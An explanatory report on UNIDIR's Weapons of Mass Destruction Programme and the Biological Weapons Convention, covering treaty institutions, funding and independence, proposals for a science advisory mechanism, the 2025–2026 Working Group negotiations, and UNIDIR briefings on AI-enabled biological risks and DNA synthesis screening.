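# UNIDIR's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme on AI and Biological Weapons

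## What is the programme, and why does it work on the Biological Weapons Convention?

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme is a team of about ten people at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. It studies nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty in force since 1975, bans biological and toxin weapons but has no inspectors or standing body of scientific advisers. Part of the programme's job is to give governments research and ideas for filling those gaps.

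### The treaty and its institutions

The BWC opened for signature in April 1972. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction, according to the *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) for countries that have not yet joined. Article I commits members never to make, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins in types or amounts that have no medical, protective or other peaceful justification. It also bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use them for hostile purposes.

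The Biological Weapons Convention defines what is banned by its purpose rather than by a list of forbidden organisms. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but not in quantities far beyond what any peaceful work could need. Article I covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies to synthetic toxins as well as natural ones. This wording has kept the ban from going out of date as biology has changed. Relying on purpose also makes the ban hard to police, because an inspector who found a tank of bacteria would still have to work out what it was for.

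The Biological Weapons Convention has no mechanism to verify compliance, according to UNIDIR's list of *Weapons of Mass Destruction* publications. Instead, the States Parties, the countries that have joined, agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports called confidence-building measures. These are due by 15 April and cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks of interest, national laws, past weapons work and vaccine plants. A country that suspects another of cheating can raise the matter with it or ask the Security Council to investigate, according to a United Nations (2025) background paper on duties under the treaty.

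UNODA counted 189 States Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention in April 2026. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the same total as of December 2025. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, gives 190, after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. The UNODA figure is safer because UNODA houses the treaty's secretariat and names every country still outside the treaty.

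States Parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Their main meeting is the Review Conference, usually held every five years. The ninth met in Geneva in late 2022, and the next is due in 2027, according to the Council of the European Union. The ninth conference also created the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention to draft measures on science, cooperation, compliance and verification. The group's Chair circulated a "rolling text" of draft measures in July 2025. A Meeting of States Parties also takes place each December, but CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, recorded that the 2023 and 2024 meetings could not hold substantive discussions.

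The convention's only permanent staff work in the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a small secretariat in Geneva that is part of UNODA. States Parties share the cost of the unit and the meetings according to the UN's scale of assessments. The sums are small. For example, UNODA estimates that Chad would owe $64 if it joined, and Israel $11,922.

The BWC has very little research capacity of its own. The equivalent treaty on chemical weapons has a full organisation behind it, the OPCW, with a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 members who serve in a personal capacity (UNIDIR, 2026). Diplomats who want to know what a BWC inspection might look like, or which advances in biology should worry them, have to get much of their analysis from outside the treaty, including from UNIDIR. Khotcholava (2026) makes the current case for such work in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address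 the biothreat spectrum*, a UNIDIR article of 25 November, arguing that biological threats now extend to AI-enabled risks, agriculture and materiel (military equipment and supplies), and that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover the full range.

### UNIDIR and the programme's place in it

UNIDIR is an autonomous institution within the United Nations, and 2025 was its forty-fifth year. The Secretary-General appoints its Director, currently the international lawyer Robin Geiss, who reports each year to the General Assembly. A Board of Trustees approves the programme of work. UNIDIR does not administer the BWC or speak for its members. The UN has recently been seeking savings under a reform drive called UN80. In its *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026), UNIDIR offers closer "strategic alignment" with UNODA but insists on the autonomy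 set out in its statute.

The institute had 77 full-time-equivalent posts in 2025 across five research programmes, two large projects and a central office. Ten of them were in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme: a head, two senior researchers, two researchers, two associate researchers, a research assistant, a project coordinator and one full-time equivalent of administrative support. The team also includes fellows and consultants. UNIDIR's undated *Weapons of Mass Destruction* page lists 21 people, six of them senior fellows.

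The programme formerly had a longer name, which UNIDIR gave in its account of 2021 as "weapons of mass destruction and other strategic weapons". James Revill heads both the programme and the institute's Space Security Programme. He is a BWC specialist. UNIDIR's *James Revill* profile lists a doctorate from the University of Bradford on how the treaty evolved, followed by a research fellowship with the Harvard Sussex Programme at the University of Sussex.

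Much of the team's work, though, is on nuclear weapons. The staffing table does not divide posts by subject, so the publications are a better guide. Of the fourteen newest items on the programme's list in May 2026, which go back to June 2024, eight are about nuclear weapons and six about biology. Seven of the nine published since January 2025 are about nuclear weapons, and one of the two on biology came from a separate UNIDIR project. This count leaves out briefings and training, which may deal more with biology, but it suggests that the BWC accounts for less than half of a small team's work.

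The programme's work on biology has also grown fairly recently. UNIDIR listed "emerging biological threats" among its new subjects in 2020, and published a study of how the BWC might review science in 2021. In 2024 the programme published several reports on transparency and verification. M. J. Espona examined six exercises, held since 2013, in which countries invited others to see how they carry out the treaty. Revill wrote a primer on models of verification, and four invited experts from India, Canada, Russia and the United States explained what they take verification to mean. The following year Sarah Ruth Opatowski surveyed ways of teaching life scientists about biosecurity. Opatowski, a junior researcher, also compiled the programme's 2026 compendium of nuclear risk-reduction proposals, which suggests that junior researchers there have to cover a wide range of subjects.

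The programme also maintains a database of national measures. Article IV obliges every State Party to turn the treaty's bans into domestic rules but leaves the method to each country, and the database lets officials see how other countries have done this.

### Which UNIDIR team does what

A UNIDIR report on biology may come from the Security and Technology Programme, led by Giacomo Persi Paoli, which handles AI and cybersecurity. Both fields now overlap with biology. That programme had 20.5 posts in 2025, making it about twice the size of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme.

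The overlap is greatest in the Science and Technology Watchtower, a three-year project (2025–2028) that monitors scientific developments with consequences for disarmament. It covers conventional arms, weapons of mass destruction, and information and communications technologies. UNIDIR calls the Watchtower cross-programmatic but reports on it under Security and Technology. People from Security and Technology also presented the project at its launch in October 2025, according to UNODA's *UNIDIR launches ‘Science and Technology Watchtower’ project* (2025).

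Outside specialists supply much of the Watchtower's expertise through three networks, one each for conventional, nuclear, and chemical and biological weapons. Jonathan Forman of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States co-chairs the chemical and biological network. UNIDIR's *Monitoring the frontiers of innovation* event page also lists Una Jakob of the German peace research institute PRIF as a co-chair. The project plan provides for one research paper a year in each disarmament area and up to two online briefings.

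A Weapons of Mass Destruction series number is weak evidence of which UNIDIR team produced a paper. *Cyberbiosecurity: A Matter of International Peace and Security?*, by Louison Mazeaud and Andraz Kastelic, deals with digital attacks on biological laboratories and production plants. It has such a number in UNIDIR's *Chemical and biological weapons* list, but Mazeaud and Kastelic wrote it for the Watchtower, and the Director's report lists cyberbiosecurity among the achievements of Security and Technology. The programme commissioned the four-expert report on verification, but the opinions in it are the experts' own.

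### Money and independence

UNIDIR is funded almost entirely by voluntary contributions. Its revenue fell from $14.3 million in 2024 to $12.7 million in 2025, while spending rose slightly to $13.6 million. Money carried over from earlier years covered the difference. The institute had 44 donors in 2025, the second-highest number in its history. Its conservative forecast for 2027 is $10.2 million in revenue and $14.4 million in spending.

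These figures are for the whole institute. The tables in the Director's report break them down by donor and type of expense, but give no budget for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme or for its work on the BWC. If spending followed headcount, the programme would cost about $2 million a year, but that is only a guess from the staffing table.

The UN's regular budget contributed about $786,000 to UNIDIR in 2025. This paid for the Director, the Executive Officer, some briefings and a few events, but no researchers' salaries. In 2014 UNIDIR told the General Assembly that this subsidy guarantees the Director's independence. A needs assessment in December 2024 supported extending it to five more posts, including three heads of programme. UNIDIR has since had to argue against a 20 per cent cut.

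Donors attach conditions to nearly all the money they give UNIDIR. In 2025 they tightly earmarked 44 per cent of donor revenue and softly earmarked another 49 per cent, meaning they tied it to a programme without fixing the details. Only 7 per cent came with no conditions. This was still an improvement on 2024, when the tightly earmarked share was 59 per cent.

The sponsors credited in UNIDIR's biological reports include Norway, Germany, France, China and Effective Giving, a philanthropic organisation. Effective Giving paid for both verification reports the programme issued in late 2024. In 2025, Germany gave the institute $1.97 million, Norway $930,000, France $201,000 and China $20,000. Effective Giving does not appear in the donor table for 2025 or the first quarter of 2026, and the programme's list to May 2026 includes no further report on BWC verification. The timing may be a coincidence,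 but it is also consistent with research following grants.

The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation and small donor to UNIDIR, argues that the rise of tightly earmarked money has given major donors, especially Western ones, a disproportionate say across the UN system. The Watchtower project gives some reason to worry that such funding could compromise UNIDIR's independence. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/529* (2025), the EU provides about €1.67 million, and UNIDIR carries out the project "under the responsibility of" the EU's foreign policy chief. UNIDIR must file quarterly reports. The project plan offers the EU a part in every event, but it also promises "independent, objective and evidence-based research".

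UNIDIR reports that an outside assessment requested by the General Assembly counted its credibility and independence among its main assets. The institute also points out that all five permanent members of the Security Council fund it, and a researcher funded by both Russia and the United States is harder to dismiss as speaking for one side. But the amounts weaken this argument. The five together gave about $859,000 in 2025, under 8 per cent of voluntary contributions, while the EU and Germany alone supplied more than a third. UNIDIR also refunded the United States roughly twice what it received from it that year.

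On this evidence, earmarking probably affects which subjects UNIDIR studies more than what it concludes about them. A programme with very little unearmarked money cannot easily study a question that no donor wants to fund, even if the question is important to the treaty.

### Working with diplomats

The programme tries to reach negotiators, and it works most closely with the ISU to do this. In April 2024, UNIDIR and UNODA ran a webinar on a scientific advisory mechanism with the Working Group's "Friends of the Chair", diplomats who help to steer particular topics. The InterAcademy Partnership advertised the webinar to scientists. The ISU and UNIDIR lead UNIDIR's *Technical Briefs series on emerging technologies and the Biological Weapons Convention*, in which specialists explain fields such as AI to delegates.

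On 20 and 21 August 2026 the two organisations held discussions alongside the Working Group's ninth session, one on how to design an advisory mechanism and one on practical tools for managing biological risk. Both ran under the Watchtower. Under the project plan agreed with the EU, the Watchtower should avoid interfering in negotiations over such mechanisms. The discussion on design came fairly close to interference because it was held next to the negotiators' own meeting, though the ISU's part in it makes it hard to call it that.

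The World Health Organization (WHO), another partner, organised the Biorisks, Biosecurity and Biological Disarmament Conference with UNIDIR and UNODA in Geneva on 4 and 5 July 2023. More than 80 people from 30 countries attended in person and another 334 followed online. The subjects of the seven panels included advances in science, dual-use governance (how to manage research that can serve both peaceful and hostile ends), disease response and verification technologies. Much of biosecurity does not belong clearly to either health ministries or foreign ministries, and the conference brought public health officials and arms control diplomats together.

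UNIDIR's first BWC Advanced Education Course lasted five months and finished in February 2025 with a week in Geneva. According to UNIDIR (2025), 25 people took part, with a focus on participants from the Global South. Britain's foreign ministry paid for the course, and UNIDIR taught it with DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats, and the French think tank Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique. Participants followed online lectures, met the Working Group's Chair and took part in a simulation about a possible science advisory mechanism. The Director's report also gives the figure of 25, but elsewhere it mentions an advanced course for 20 emerging leaders from the Global South, which is probably the same course.

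UNIDIR rates the results highly. It reports "plaudits" from the Working Group for its BWC activities and quotes a participant who said the course had "significantly deepened" their understanding. These are UNIDIR's statements about its own work, in documents that also go to donors. The attendance figures are easier to trust. Participants told UNIDIR that they intended to write working papers, draft policies and train colleagues at home, but what they planned at the end of a course is weak evidence of what they did afterwards.

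## How could the treaty keep up with science?

Article XII of the BWC requires Review Conferences to take new science into account, but they usually meet only every five years, and the growth of biotechnology research outpaces that schedule. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, 2021) counts 492 publications on biotechnology in 1990 and 3,519 in 2018. The number of countries producing them rose from 31 to 113 over the same period.

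States Parties held expert meetings on science between Review Conferences. In 2016 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, listed problems with these meetings. Governments fixed the topics up to five years ahead, non-specialists took up too much of the discussion, and visiting scientists described their advances without explaining what these meant for the treaty. The meetings also had no way to answer specific questions from governments.

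States have proposed better ways to review science since the first Review Conference in 1980, when Argentina asked for a "periodic evaluation". The Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany proposed a group of scientific experts in 1986, the European Union a scientific advisory panel in 2001, and twelve Latin American countries regular meetings of government experts in 2006. By 2016 the main disagreement was over who should take part. Russia wanted a committee of 20, appointed by the treaty's three regional groups, while the United States, Britain and three Nordic countries wanted every State Party to be able to nominate experts. In 2019 Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden proposed a forum of 21 members, although Sweden had earlier supported open nominations.

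### The 2021 study

The UNIDIR study was a joint project with the German government and the ISU. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme deserves only part of the credit, because Anand and Persi Paoli worked in Security and Technology. Germany had put forward its own proposal, but the study presented the rival approach fairly and gave its most favourable assessment to a model other than Germany's.

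Revill and colleagues reviewed 20 advisory bodies outside the BWC, interviewed 19 people with experience of such bodies, and went through past proposals. They also sent an anonymous survey to all 183 countries that then belonged to the treaty.

The study examined the Scientific Advisory Board of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, among other bodies. The board's 25 members serve three-year terms, renewable once, and elect their own chair every year. A meeting costs about $45,000. The board has brought in outside knowledge through temporary working groups and workshops with the international chemists' union. Members serve in a personal capacity but have not always been independent. Earlier research cited in the study found that some had stayed very close to their national delegations.

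The OPCW model is hard to copy because its Director-General chooses the board's members from government nominations and usually decides what to ask them. The BWC has no Director-General, so any science body for the treaty needs another way to pick experts and set their questions, and governments that distrust one another have to agree on that method.

Of the survey's 42 respondents, 39 called a review mechanism "important" or "essential". They disagreed about who should participate. Twenty-three preferred a limited number of experts and 12 preferred some form of open-ended membership, with both the Western and the non-aligned respondents divided. They agreed more about what the mechanism should cover. All 41 who answered that question wanted it to cover risks from new science, and 37 also wanted it to cover benefits.

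Respondents split most clearly over international cooperation, the subject of Article X. Of the 17 non-aligned respondents, 16 considered it an important or essential topic, compared with only 7 of the 16 Western ones. A mechanism limited to identifying dangers would therefore have had trouble gaining support from many of the countries it needed.

The 42 replies came from 23 per cent of the treaty's members at the time. Governments could choose whether to answer, and those already interested in a science mechanism had more reason to do so. The non-aligned group is by far the largest of the three, but it sent only one more reply than the Western group, 18 to 17. A few governments first sent conflicting answers from different departments, and UNIDIR had to ask them to settle on one.

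The survey shows that 39 governments, about a fifth of the States Parties, were willing to support a mechanism and that three had reservations. It also helps show what supporters disagreed about. The 93 per cent support among respondents cannot be assumed to hold for all States Parties, and Revill and colleagues describe their results as illustrative rather than statistically significant. The survey also cannot predict the outcome of a decision by consensus, because any government could block it, including the 141 that did not reply.

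### Three models and their costs

Revill and colleagues worked out three models. All have a chair and two vice-chairs, one from each regional group. In the limited and open-ended models, members would seek consensus on reports but record minority views.

| Model | Who takes part | Who sets the questions | Who writes the advice | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 20–30 experts whom states nominate, for up to two three-year terms | The Review Conference; the chairs of two yearly meetings can add topics | The members, at a one-week meeting and a three-day one | $405,090, or $329,630 with only one meeting in person |
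| Open-ended | One or two experts from any interested state | The Review Conference sets a broad mandate; any state can submit a question | The participants, online after a one-week meeting | $319,030 |
| Hybrid | An open meeting, followed by a committee of 20 | Not specified | An ISU official writes a factual report; the committee adds implications and recommendations | $399,873 |

The limited model offers continuity, because members who serve for years get to know the treaty and what diplomats need from them. But 25 people cannot cover all of modern biology, so the group would need temporary working groups or a list of specialists to call on.

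An open-ended body could draw on far more expertise and would satisfy countries that regard taking part as a right. But governments can send whomever they like, which may pull the discussion towards politics, and a changing set of participants will find it harder to agree on useful recommendations.

The hybrid is meant to combine the breadth of the open meeting with the focus of the committee, but it would take more organisation. According to the paper, the first two models might look quite similar in practice, because a small committee would have to bring in outsiders and many countries would never send anyone to an open meeting.

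The cost estimates are rough, and none includes language interpretation. The open-ended model looks cheapest partly because the total leaves out what most governments would pay for their own experts. The hybrid budget covers travel for 25 committee members, although the model is described as having 20, and correcting this would save about $15,000. The week in Geneva for 20 sponsored experts also costs $5,000 more in the open-ended budget than in the hybrid one. These discrepancies hardly affect the comparison, because the largest item in every model is the same $188,580 for a full-time science post in the ISU. Revill and colleagues estimate that many States Parties would pay less than $100 a year for any of the three models, so cost is a poor reason for choosing between them.

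### How each model would handle a new AI tool

Suppose a company releases an AI tool for designing proteins a month after a Review Conference, and a government wants to know whether the tool makes toxins easier to produce. That question is not on the agenda the conference has just agreed.

In the limited model, the chairs of the yearly Meeting of States Parties and the expert meeting on science could add protein-design software to the agenda, with help from the Implementation Support Unit (ISU). The 25 or so experts would discuss it at their next one-week meeting. If only one or two of them understood the software, they would have to invite guests or set up a temporary working group. The same experts would meet again to draft a report, and they would still be serving the following year if a more powerful version came out.

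In the open-ended model, the government could submit its question directly. The chair of the Meeting of States Parties, the ISU and the body's leaders would write a scoping paper to turn it into a question scientists can answer. "Is this tool dangerous?" might become "Which steps in making a toxin does it shorten, and for people with what training?" Countries with strong AI research could send specialists, while many poorer ones would depend on sponsorship. The people who wrote the report might not return to update it.

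In the hybrid, specialists at the open meeting, including some from outside government, would describe what the tool can do. An ISU official would record the technical findings. The committee would then work out what the findings mean for the treaty and present a short paper to the Meeting of States Parties. Separating the evidence from the advice makes the reasoning easier to check. But the specialists' caveats could be lost in the added stage, because the people writing the recommendations may not be the ones who know the software.

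### From decision to draft

The Ninth Review Conference in 2022 decided to develop a mechanism on science "with a view to establishing" it, but did not create one. It asked the Working Group to recommend how to do so, and made an almost identical decision about a mechanism on cooperation under Article X. Revill and colleagues had correctly warned in 2021 that a science body was unlikely to win consensus except as part of a wider package.

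The Working Group's Chair set out a full design in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), dated 1 October. It is a hybrid with the following parts:

- a Review Group, to which every State Party may nominate one expert, meeting for four days a year
- a Reporting Committee of 25 experts appointed by the Review Conference, meeting twice a year for three days each time
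- temporary working groups of up to 15 people, who may come from outside the mechanism.

The Review Group would write a broad review of each topic, and the Reporting Committee would use it to prepare findings and recommendations. Both would work by consensus but record minority views. The mechanism would have no power to decide policy. Members would serve as individuals, declare conflicts of interest and meet in closed session.

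This design could be slow. Under the October draft, the Review Conference chooses broad themes and the Meeting of States Parties may assign specific topics within them. If the AI tool came out in January, the meeting could assign it in December, the Review Group would discuss it by the following March, and the committee would report that December, almost two years after the release. Members can shorten this by adding items to their own agendas, if the items fall within the mandate. The Chair can also propose a temporary working group, which goes ahead if no State Party objects in writing and someone funds it.

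The draft allows for more staff than the 2021 study did. One annex provides for three new ISU posts dedicated to the science mechanism, though in another the same three posts also appear to cover the Article X mechanism and other tasks. At the study's cost per post, three would cost about $566,000 a year, more than any complete model in the study.

### Did the study shape the draft?

The resemblance to UNIDIR's hybrid is close. Both combine an open body with a small committee that turns a technical review into advice, and both include a chair with two deputies. The three-year terms, renewable once, match the study's limited model. Revill and colleagues wrote that earlier reports had sometimes treated limited and open-ended participation as the only two options, so presenting a third was a contribution.

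However, the draft does not credit the study, and governments had already proposed most of its elements. Under the draft, those choosing committee members are to consider their "publications, scientific, academic or professional activities, distinctions and international experience", a phrase that also appears in Russia's 2016 proposal. A line about expertise in relevant scientific fields closely matches the 2019 German, Dutch and Swedish paper. The OPCW already used temporary working groups.

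The negotiators' draft also differs from the study on several points. In UNIDIR's hybrid, an ISU official writes the first report, whereas in the draft the national experts write it and must agree on the text. UNIDIR would let the chair of the Meeting of States Parties select the committee, but the draft leaves this to the Review Conference. Outside scientists could take part in UNIDIR's open meeting, while under the draft they would generally need the Chair's written approval even to observe.

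There is little direct evidence that people used the study. The Trench's *Staring at disarmament’s Rubik Cube*, an analysis written a year before the Ninth Review Conference, draws on the study's survey and mentions its cost estimates. This shows that specialists read the study, but not that negotiators did. The InterAcademy Partnership had already compared possible designs in 2016, so UNIDIR was not the only outside adviser.

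The study probably made a compromise easier to picture and its cost easier to estimate. But a hybrid is a predictable outcome when two camps each have to give way, and they might well have reached it without UNIDIR.

### Should a science body wait?

The three governments with reservations in the survey thought a review mechanism was not justified while the treaty had no verification mechanism, or no institution to put Article X into practice. The Trench suggests that the one country that answered "not important" may have been Iran. The survey was anonymous, so this is a guess, but it fits a 2015 paper in which Iran argued that only an authorised body should monitor science, and that states could create one through a legally binding agreement.

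This position reflects a serious worry that if an international panel labels a technology "dual use", exporters will have a reason to withhold it. Poorer countries could then lose access to equipment for making vaccines or diagnosing disease while getting nothing in return. Iran has complained for years that governments misuse the label to justify trade restrictions.

One reply is that the need for advice does not depend on verification. Review Conferences already have to consider new science, and governments need to understand it to write sensible national laws. Waiting could also delay verification, because nobody can design inspections without knowing how laboratories and production methods are changing. Under the October draft, a new group on verification would study this.

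On the worry about trade, the draft would have the science mechanism advise on benefits as well as risks and help share new knowledge among States Parties. The body running the Article X mechanism would work with it to find opportunities for cooperation. A government could still use a scientific report to defend an export ban, but it can impose such a ban without one.

The case for waiting is weak on the merits, but it still affects the negotiations because a government that cares little about science advice can withhold its consent until it gets something else. The Ninth Review Conference met part of the demand by pairing the science mechanism with one on Article X, and negotiators have kept the two texts parallel. But this pairing means a dispute over trade or aid can now delay a science body that most delegations accept.

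### The negotiations since 2025

The Ninth Review Conference had urged the Working Group to finish before the end of 2025, but a procedural deadlock in December prevented the group from adopting a final report, according to SIPRI. The group called an extra session for February 2026, using days from its August meeting.

CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the disputes in February over the science mechanism. Some delegations wanted its reports to require consensus, though many of these accepted that a report could set out opposing views. Others feared that rigid rules would hinder the experts. Delegations also disagreed over whether a yearly meeting could create temporary working groups or whether only a Review Conference could do so, which might mean waiting five years. They also debated whether the mechanism should lapse unless each Review Conference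 renewed it.

By the second day of the August session, delegations had provisionally agreed 90.6 per cent of the whole report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) cautions that governments need not stand by any of these passages if the full text is not adopted. It names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had objected in recent sessions. There were also other disagreements. Only the United States declined to join a compromise on geography and gender in the choice of experts, and delegations could not settle how to deal with an expert who hides a conflict of interest.

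The Chair set aside two of the hardest subjects, the role of consensus and the powers of the yearly Meeting of States Parties, which both directly affect the science mechanism. Smaller groups made more progress. CBW Events reported that they agreed on the paragraph about setting up temporary working groups and most of the one about choosing the mechanism's leaders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, also reported progress on annual reports and on compilations for future Review Conferences in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Controls on transfers of biological materials and technology remained deeply contested.

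UNIDIR and the ISU held a discussion on scientific advice alongside this session. Speakers drew on the experience of the OPCW board, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers and the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations. According to UNIDIR, they argued that publishing dissenting views can be more useful than forcing agreement, and that scientists need to give diplomats short, readable briefs. The point about dissent was relevant to the question of consensus that the Chair had put aside. But the Working Group had been negotiating a hybrid for months by then, so the event came too late to have much effect on the basic structure.

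The August session ended with only a procedural report. The ISU circulated a seventh revision of the draft on 27 August, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The Working Group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. The Meeting of States Parties follows from 14 to 16 December and is due to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. That conference would have to approve the mechanism unless States Parties called a special conference first. The Chair has told delegations that they may need to find ways for the 2027 conference to put parts of the package into effect immediately, because measures that only start a further process might have to wait until the Eleventh Review Conference in 2032.

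## What does the programme say about AI and biological weapons?

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme has published little of its own on AI. UNIDIR's main early report, in 2020, came from the Security and Technology Programme, and the two programmes produced a paper on cyberbiosecurity together in 2025. Since then UNIDIR has mostly brought AI to diplomats through briefings with outside speakers. UNIDIR generally holds that AI could both help and harm the aims of the BWC, and that States Parties should study it regularly. None of this work involved testing AI models, so evidence on how much AI raises the risk has to come from elsewhere.

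### The 2020 life sciences report

*Advances in Science and Technology in the Life Sciences* (Warmbrod, Revill and Connell, 2020) tries to look ten years ahead. Revill was then a researcher in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme, and the other two worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The Security and Technology Programme, funded by four European governments and Microsoft, issued the report.

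The report covered tools for reading, writing and editing DNA; nanotechnology; and big data, machine learning and AI. It traced their effects on immunology, neuroscience, human genetics and reproduction, agriculture, and infectious disease. Genetics took up the most space, partly because costs had fallen so fast. Sequencing a human genome cost more than $10 million in 2003 and about $1,000 by the time of the report.

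Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, got less than two pages. Warmbrod and colleagues expected it to speed up research on disease and help investigators recognise engineered organisms. But they warned that someone could also use it to identify new toxins or find populations unusually vulnerable to an infection, and that automation would reduce human oversight, so errors or tampering might go unnoticed.

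The report's concern about protein engineering anticipated the biodesign tools (AI models that help design proteins and other biological parts) that diplomats now discuss. But its passage on AI does not mention chatbots or the possibility that AI could coach an untrained person, which is now central to the debate. The report's table of possible consequences is also very speculative. Under AI, it lists "mind control" and drones that monitor pests, without estimating how likely either is.

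Warmbrod and colleagues did not think new biological weapons were inevitable. They wrote that significant weapons would probably still take considerable resources and expertise, and that Article I of the BWC already covers any new agent. They suggested that States Parties analyse science in depth during and between BWC meetings, including at the next Review Conference. UNIDIR's study of review mechanisms, published the following year, described how they might do this.

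### Digital attacks on biology

*Cyberbiosecurity* (Mazeaud and Kastelic, 2025) defines cyberbiosecurity as a set of practices for dealing with digital threats to systems that combine biology and computing, but acknowledges that specialists have not agreed on a definition. Mazeaud worked in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme and Kastelic in Security and Technology.

Their definition covers accidents as well as attacks. For example, a software fault could put the genome of a dangerous virus online. An intruder might only copy data, or might change how a system works, and copying data can be preparation for changing the system.

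The possible harm varies widely. At the minor end, an attacker could falsify a farm's sensor data and damage that year's crop. More seriously, an attacker could tamper with an automated production system and make its product useless or harmful, stop a laboratory from supplying vaccines during a pandemic, or disable the equipment that keeps pathogens contained. These examples are hypothetical, but Mazeaud and Kastelic cite real attacks on healthcare and pharmaceutical organisations during the COVID-19 pandemic. They do not estimate how likely an attack on a biological laboratory is.

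Mazeaud and Kastelic discuss AI only briefly, mainly as a way to find new antibiotics, and give more weight to automation. They describe "cloud labs", where researchers order experiments remotely and robots carry them out, as a way to make science cheaper and more accessible. In *AI and bio threat assessments*, Vogel records the concern that someone might one day use such labs to produce weapons on demand.

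Diplomats have barely discussed this. Mazeaud and Kastelic cite three BWC working papers, submitted by Canada, Russia and the European Union in 2021 and 2022, all of which mention the subject only in passing. Separate UN talks on cybersecurity produced 11 voluntary norms for states. Some protect critical infrastructure, but they do not necessarily cover farms, medicine or drug production.

National action is also limited. The database of national measures that UNIDIR runs with VERTIC, a London non-profit that works on verification, listed some form of cyberbiosecurity measure for 20 of the 187 States Parties at the time. That count may be too high, because it includes Pakistan, whose law bans interference with critical infrastructure in general and may not cover biotechnology.

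Mazeaud and Kastelic make modest proposals. They want specialists to clarify the concept, the BWC Working Group to consider it in its discussions on science, and the UN cyber talks to cover it too. They also suggest that countries share good practice through UNIDIR's databases. The paper proposes no security standards for laboratories, and a laboratory manager would get more practical help from the World Health Organization's 2024 biosecurity guidance, which explains how to include cybersecurity in a risk assessment.

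### The technical briefs

UNIDIR's joint briefs with the ISU address AI more directly. UNIDIR says the briefs should turn complex technical trends into policy options and support the diplomats who lead the Working Group's discussions on science.

The session on biodesign tools took place on 26 November 2025. UNIDIR's event page, *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025), lists speakers from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank), the research institute RAND Europe, SynBio Africa and University College Cork. An ISU official moderated, and no UNIDIR researcher was on the panel. UNIDIR posted a recording but no written summary, so a delegate with little time will find the session hard to use.

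Two months later, one of the panellists, RAND researcher Zakaria (2026), set out her views in the webinar slides *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. She argues that models which speed up vaccine research could also help someone develop new pathogens or get round existing countermeasures. She treats biodesign tools as a different kind of threat from chatbots and calls for structured monitoring. UNIDIR's page does not adopt these views.

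On 4 December 2025, a brief presented the cyberbiosecurity paper. Mazeaud, who had by then moved to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, spoke with researchers from universities in Pakistan, Singapore and Britain, according to UNIDIR's *Cyberbiosecurity* (2025).

The brief of 5 February 2026 covered frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Its speakers came from the EU AI Office, the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk), Concordia AI (a Chinese AI safety organisation) and the University of Cambridge. None represented a company that builds such models. UNIDIR's description of the session, *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026), states that these systems offer significant benefits but "may also introduce new challenges for biosecurity governance". This is one of UNIDIR's clearest statements on frontier AI and the treaty, and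 it is cautious enough for almost any government to accept. The session considered how risk-based rules, early oversight and international cooperation could help without restricting peaceful uses under Article X.

A briefing on quantum technology followed on 19 May 2026. A Security and Technology researcher moderated it under the Watchtower project. UNIDIR's *Quantum innovation and chemical–biological security* (2026) does not list the ISU as a partner. UNIDIR described most quantum technologies as still at an early stage, so the briefing was more about future dangers than present ones.

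### RAND's risk index and DNA screening

UNIDIR's session of 21 August 2026, *Applied science and technology tools for prevention, risk assessment and biorisk governance*, presented practical tools. The speakers included staff from RAND Europe and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Neither organisation's tool is a UNIDIR product.

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed the misuse potential of 57 advanced biological AI tools. They rated 13 red, for high concern, and 15 amber, for case-by-case follow-up. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a successor to this assessment that will track new tools continuously and give governments early warnings. It will also include a calculator that developers can use to assess their own models, though RAND stresses that a result will not certify that a model is safe.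 UNIDIR reported that the approach aims to find high-risk capabilities early without blanket restrictions on research.

About half the tools in the index raised some concern. This share applies only to the state-of-the-art tools that RAND and its partner examined, and a red rating does not mean that anyone has misused the tool. RAND plans to publish summaries from the new observatory but reserve detailed assessments for "trusted government audiences". This creates a diplomatic problem, because a BWC science mechanism could not easily rely on evidence that only some of its members may read.

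Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order by checking whether it matches a dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. IBBIS offers an open-source screening tool, the Common Mechanism, and a map of DNA synthesis rules. UNIDIR reported that the two cover more than fifty regulatory frameworks.

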